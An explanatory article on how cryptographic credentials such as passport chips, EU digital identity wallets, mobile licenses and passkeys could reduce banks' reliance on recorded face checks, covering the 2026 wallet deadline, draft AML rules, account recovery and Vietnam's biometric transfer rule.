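A bank can ask a customer for a signature made with a secret key inside their passport or phone. No recording of the customer contains such a signature, so the bank doesn't have to decide whether a face on a screen is real. Passport chips, digital wallets and passkeys all work this way. But most European Union countries will miss the December 2026 deadline for offering a wallet. People may also still have to show their faces when they first get a credential or lose the phone that holds it.

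### Why a recorded signature is useless

A digital signature depends on a private key, kept secret on the customer's device, and a linked public key that anyone may have. In an example with unrealistically small numbers, her phone's private key is 7 and the bank holds the public key (33, 3).

The bank sends a random number, 5. The phone raises it to the 7th power, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 14. The bank raises 14 to the 3rd power and divides by 33. The remainder is 5, the number the bank sent, so the signature is valid.

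If a criminal recorded that 14 and tries it at the next login, when the bank's random number is 8, the bank rejects it. The right answer is now 2, and 14 still gives 5 instead of 8. Real keys are so long that nobody can work out the private key from the public one with today's computers, so a thief who copies the bank's public keys gains almost nothing.

### Reading a passport chip

A customer opening an account holds her passport against her phone, and the check proceeds as follows:

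1. The app uses the document number, birth date and expiration date printed in the passport to unlock the chip.
2. The phone reads the chip's files, which include her details and a digital portrait.
3. The software checks the issuing country's signature. The country signed a list of codes, one computed from each file, so an altered portrait would no longer match its code.
4. On many passports, the chip then proves that it is the original by using a private key that software can't copy out of it.

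Two of the Hong Kong fraud rings altered the portrait on an identity card. The third step would expose that alteration on any document with a readable chip. The fourth step is necessary because a perfect copy of the files would pass the first three. A vendor that stores chip contents, as Entrust does for some clients, has such a copy.

The chip shows that the passport is genuine, but not that the person holding it is its owner. The bank still has to compare the chip's portrait with a selfie, so it may end up storing both. That portrait has no glare or printed pattern across it, so it is better material for a face clone than a photograph of the passport page.

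### Presenting a license or identity from a phone

A mobile driver's license is a signed version of the license in a phone app. The EU Digital Identity Wallet, which rests on the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014) as amended in 2024, can hold a national identity and other documents as well. Both follow roughly the same steps:

1. The phone creates a private key in its secure hardware. The issuer, usually a government agency, signs a credential that ties the holder's details to the matching public key.
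2. The bank sends a request that lists the details it wants and includes a fresh random number. The app shows the customer the request.
3. She unlocks the phone and approves. The phone sends the details with the issuer's signature, and adds its own signature over the random number.
4. The bank checks both signatures and whether the issuer has withdrawn the credential.

A thief who has a customer's selfie, liveness video and license scan can't complete the third step without the customer's phone. The bank receives text, and gets a picture only if it asks for one.

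The holder can also reveal some details and hide others, which is called selective disclosure. Suppose the credential contains her name, address, birth date and the statement "over 21". The issuer pairs each item with a random number, computes a code from each pair and signs the list of four codes. At a bar, her phone reveals only "over 21" and its random number. The scanner recomputes that code and finds it on the signed list. The random numbers keep the bar from working out her birth date by trial and error, as a thief could with hashed license numbers.

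A bar that checked ages with signed credentials would have no license images that could be stolen in a breach. *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* (McConvey, 2026) argues that the IDScan.net breach strengthens the case for such credentials.

With selective disclosure, the phone shows the same signed list at every bar, so two bars could compare lists and recognize the same visitor. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the scanner verify that the phone holds a valid "over 21" credential without receiving the list or the signature. In one simple form, the scanner sends random questions, each of which a phone without the credential could answer correctly only half the time. The chance that such a phone would answer 20 in a row correctly is less than one in a million. The phone mixes new random numbers into every answer, so the bars can't recognize a visitor by comparing answers.

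A bank learns much more about its customers than a bar does. The European Union's *Identification and verification of the identity of customers and beneficial owners* (2024) requires a bank to collect a customer's full name, place and date of birth, and nationalities, among other things. If her electronic identity lacks a required detail, the draft rules in Springlex's *Article 32 Electronic identification means and relevant qualified trust services* require the bank to get it another way. A wallet therefore does little to hide a customer's identity from her bank, though it can keep the bank from storing images of her face.

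### Signing in with a passkey

A passkey replaces the password for an existing account, such as one at a bank. When the customer sets it up, her phone creates a pair of keys for that bank alone and sends the bank the public key. At each login, the bank sends a random number, she unlocks the phone with a PIN, finger or face, and the phone signs the number with the private key. Any face matching happens on the phone, and no image leaves it.

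The phone uses the key only with the web address where it was registered, so a fake banking site gets no usable signature. Malware is harder to stop, because a criminal who controls the phone, as in the remote-control fraud in Changsha, may be able to make it sign for him.

| Method | What the bank receives | What it needs to keep | Where a face check may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport chip | Signed details and portrait | Details and the result, plus any copies the law requires | Comparing the holder with the portrait |
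| Mobile license or wallet | Requested details and two signatures | Details and evidence of the check | Issuing the credential |
| Passkey | A signature over a random number | The public key | Opening the account, and recovering it |

### Few wallets by the deadline

EU countries have until December 24, 2026, to offer a digital identity wallet. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 had delivered one and that the rest would miss the deadline. A Latvian official said in Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) that practically no country would meet the deadline. The European Commission was still working on certification requirements.

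The two accounts may differ because a country can release an app before anyone has certified it as a wallet. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, a vendor's tracker last updated on October 26, counts three wallets in production, eight in public pilots and 22 in closed ones, across 37 jurisdictions inside and outside the EU. It lists Denmark's app as "Live / Pending", although the app doesn't yet have all the functions of an EU wallet.

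Estonia has long had electronic identity cards, but it opened its tender for a digital identity wallet supplier only in May 2026. RIA, the Estonian agency running the tender, says in *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* that concluding the contract could take about a year. Romania has launched a wallet, according to Liang's *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (2026). Germany plans to launch its own on January 2, 2027, with around 40 partners (Liang, *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’*, 2026).

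The German wallet's first version will identify people and present credentials, but it won't authorize payments or create legally binding electronic signatures. Demand is uncertain too. Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap* cites a survey by IDnow, an identity company, in which 51% of consumers in France and Germany had never heard of the wallet.

In the United States, more than a dozen states issue mobile licenses, but coverage is still uneven. The federal identification rule allows banks to accept a mobile license but does not require them to.

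### What European banks will have to accept and keep

According to RIA, public services must accept the wallets from the end of 2026, and some private firms, possibly including banks, from the end of 2027. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation will push banks toward accepting them slightly earlier. It applies from July 10, 2027, according to Nonnemann's *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*.

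The Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), a new EU body, has been writing the detailed rules. Its February 2026 draft (*Article 7 Verification measures conducted on a non-face-to-face basis*, 2026) requires a bank with a remote customer to use either an electronic identity that meets one of the EU's two higher assurance levels or an approved trust service. The bank may check a document and face remotely only if neither is available or the customer can't reasonably be expected to provide one, and it must be able to justify the exception to its supervisor.

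The fallback is much worse for anyone worried about archives, because the draft requires the bank to keep copies of what it verified. The stored records, "including images, videos, sound and data", must remain readable so that somebody can verify them later. The same article would therefore reduce the number of recorded checks and require banks to keep the recordings from those that remain. The archive would grow by a tenth as many people each year if nine in ten new customers used a wallet, but by nine-tenths as many if only one in ten did.

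AMLA finished its final draft on September 30, 2026, after receiving 325 responses to the earlier draft, and the Commission still has to adopt it (AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026)). According to Liang's *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR* (2026), the final draft still covers alternative ways to sign up customers online. The European Banking Federation had asked to keep using existing remote checks until the new electronic identity tools are fully available. The request is reasonable because so few wallets exist, but a temporary exception could last for years.

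### Issuing a credential and replacing a lost phone

Someone has to verify who the customer is before signing a credential in her name. If the issuing agency does this from a selfie, as with IDs in Apple's Wallet, fewer companies hold images of her face. But each mistake is more serious, because an impostor who fools the agency gets a credential that every bank will trust.

A country can avoid a new face check by relying on an identity people already have. Italians activate their wallet with an electronic identity card or with SPID, a national login that has 41.5 million registered users, according to the vendor's tracker. The wallet is then only as reliable as the earlier identity check. If an impostor used a cloned face to obtain the login, the wallet would still produce valid signatures for the impostor.

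Recorded checks could also return by law. Experts advising Germany's Left Party object to a clause in a draft identity act that would let a ministry approve new identification methods without a vote in parliament. They fear the clause will bring back video identification, which German healthcare has phased out over security concerns.

The wallet may itself contain a photograph of the user's face. The Commission dropped a plan to require one in every wallet and would instead have member states include it but let citizens opt out, though not every country is expected to follow. A bank that requested the photograph and kept it would have a clean, signed portrait of the customer, so the wallet would improve the bank's archive instead of replacing it.

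Recovery is a bigger weakness for accounts that already exist. A customer who loses her phone also loses the private key stored on it, so the bank needs another way to recognize her. If the bank asks for a selfie video, an impostor can bypass the key by claiming to have lost the phone and submitting a stolen recording. If such recordings pass the video check once in 20 attempts, the attacker has a 1 in 20 chance of taking over the account on each attempt, however strong the passkey is.

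Recovery also needs a picture for comparison. If 3% of a bank's million customers lost their key each year, the bank would run 30,000 recovery checks a year. To do those checks by face, it might keep a reference picture of every customer.

There are ways to recover an account without a stored face:

- The customer can register a second device or keep a printed recovery code.
- She can read her passport chip again, and the bank can compare the portrait with a new selfie and delete both.
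- She can visit a branch.
- Apple, Google or another company can back up her passkeys, so that a new phone receives the old keys.

Backing up the keys to an account with a technology company is the easiest option for most people, but anyone who takes over that account may get the keys. The weak point then moves from the bank to the technology company, because the company's account recovery process now also protects the bank account. A printed code avoids this dependence, but many people will lose theirs.

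### People without a wallet, and people who don't want one

A customer may have no suitable phone or no document from which to create a credential. Intesi Group's *EUDI Wallets* notes that people can get a wallet only from the country that provides their identity, and that some countries offer one only to citizens. A foreign resident might therefore depend on a wallet that their home country does not yet offer.

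Supporters reply that nobody has to use the wallet. RIA says it is voluntary and generally free, and that identity cards and other electronic identities will continue to work. According to Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, AMLA's draft also lets banks use "other credible means" to get details from people who are homeless or otherwise vulnerable. These answers address access better than privacy. People without any electronic identity would go through the recorded check, so the remaining archives might hold mostly recordings of people who had no alternative.

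Privacy groups worry that signed credentials will make people easier to track. Digital rights groups warned in Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) that the safeguards aren't ready. A study for Germany's national consumer federation found that companies receiving these credentials could combine their data to link a user's activity across services.

epicenter.works, a digital rights group, objects that the Commission weakened the wallet's ability to distinguish services with a legal duty to identify people from those without one. A bank needs proof of a customer's legal name, but a social network usually doesn't. The group says that Facebook and TikTok would be able to get the same irrefutable identification as a bank.

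The European Union's *eIDAS Regulation* (2024) partly addresses the critics' concerns. Companies must register the data they intend to request and may not ask for more, and people may use pseudonyms where no law requires their identity. The preamble only recommends that member states build in techniques such as zero-knowledge proofs, and the first German wallet will not support pseudonymous logins. The critics have the stronger argument until wallets include these features.

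### Limiting the loss when an impostor gets in

Banks can also limit what an impostor can do after getting into an account. Suppose an impostor registers a new phone and takes over an account holding $20,000. If the bank limits new devices to $500 a day for the first three days, and the customer notices after two, she loses at most $1,000 instead of the full $20,000.

The delay works only if a warning reaches her by a route the impostor doesn't control. GoldPickaxe intercepted its victims' text messages, so texting them a warning would have been a poor choice. A message to the previously registered phone is better, if she still has it.

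Singapore uses this approach. Under its payment guidelines, banks should block high-risk actions, such as adding payees or raising limits, for at least 12 hours after a customer activates a security token on a new device. Since October 2024, banks in Britain have been able to hold a payment they reasonably suspect is fraudulent until the end of the fourth business day. Neither country appears to have published figures that separate the effect of these delays from that of other fraud measures.

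Confirmation through a bank's app can defeat a voice clone. When a caller claims to be a customer, the employee sends a request to the customer's registered phone, and she approves it with the phone's key, which a clone of her voice can't do. Some apps also show whether the bank is really calling, which helps when an impostor pretends to be the bank. Neither method helps if a criminal has persuaded the customer to approve a payment herself.

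When an impostor opens a new account using someone else's face, that person gets no warning because she was never the bank's customer. Low limits on new accounts are more useful in that case. The third Hong Kong ring used its accounts mainly for laundering, so a cap on the money passing through a new account would have hurt it more than stricter loan decisions.

### Vietnam's face check for larger transfers

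Vietnam added face checks to bank transfers. Since July 1, 2024, customers have had to show their face for a transfer of 10 million dong (about $380) or more, or once their transfers exceed 20 million dong in a day. The State Bank of Vietnam issued the rule, Decision 2345, in December 2023, according to its *Adding one more protective shield to better protect customers using banking services* (2024). VietNamNet reported that customers must also pass a biometric check before their first transaction in a banking app and before using a different device from the one they last used.

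The rule has a clear advantage over a check only at account opening. If someone sells his account to a money launderer, he must still show his face for every large transfer, or the buyer must fake it. A thief who has only a stolen password and one-time code can no longer empty an account quickly, but he can still take about $750 a day with two transfers of 9.9 million dong, which stay below both limits.

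The drawback is a large new collection of biometric data. Banks had collected it for about 38 million accounts by September 26, 2024, less than three months after the rule took effect (DNHN's *Significant drop in fraud cases following nearly three months of biometric authentication* (2024)). VietNamNet lists chip-based identity cards and the government's VNeID accounts as alternatives to biometric data stored by banks, so some of the matching doesn't depend on the banks' own files.

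A central bank official said the rule had contributed significantly to curbing online fraud. This is the closest evidence to a measured effect for any of these payment controls, but it comes from the regulator that wrote the rule and covers less than three months. Criminals may have needed that long to adapt. VietNamNet's *Hackers can steal money even when facial authentication is required* reported that theft was still possible, and GoldPickaxe appeared in Thailand soon after a similar rule there.
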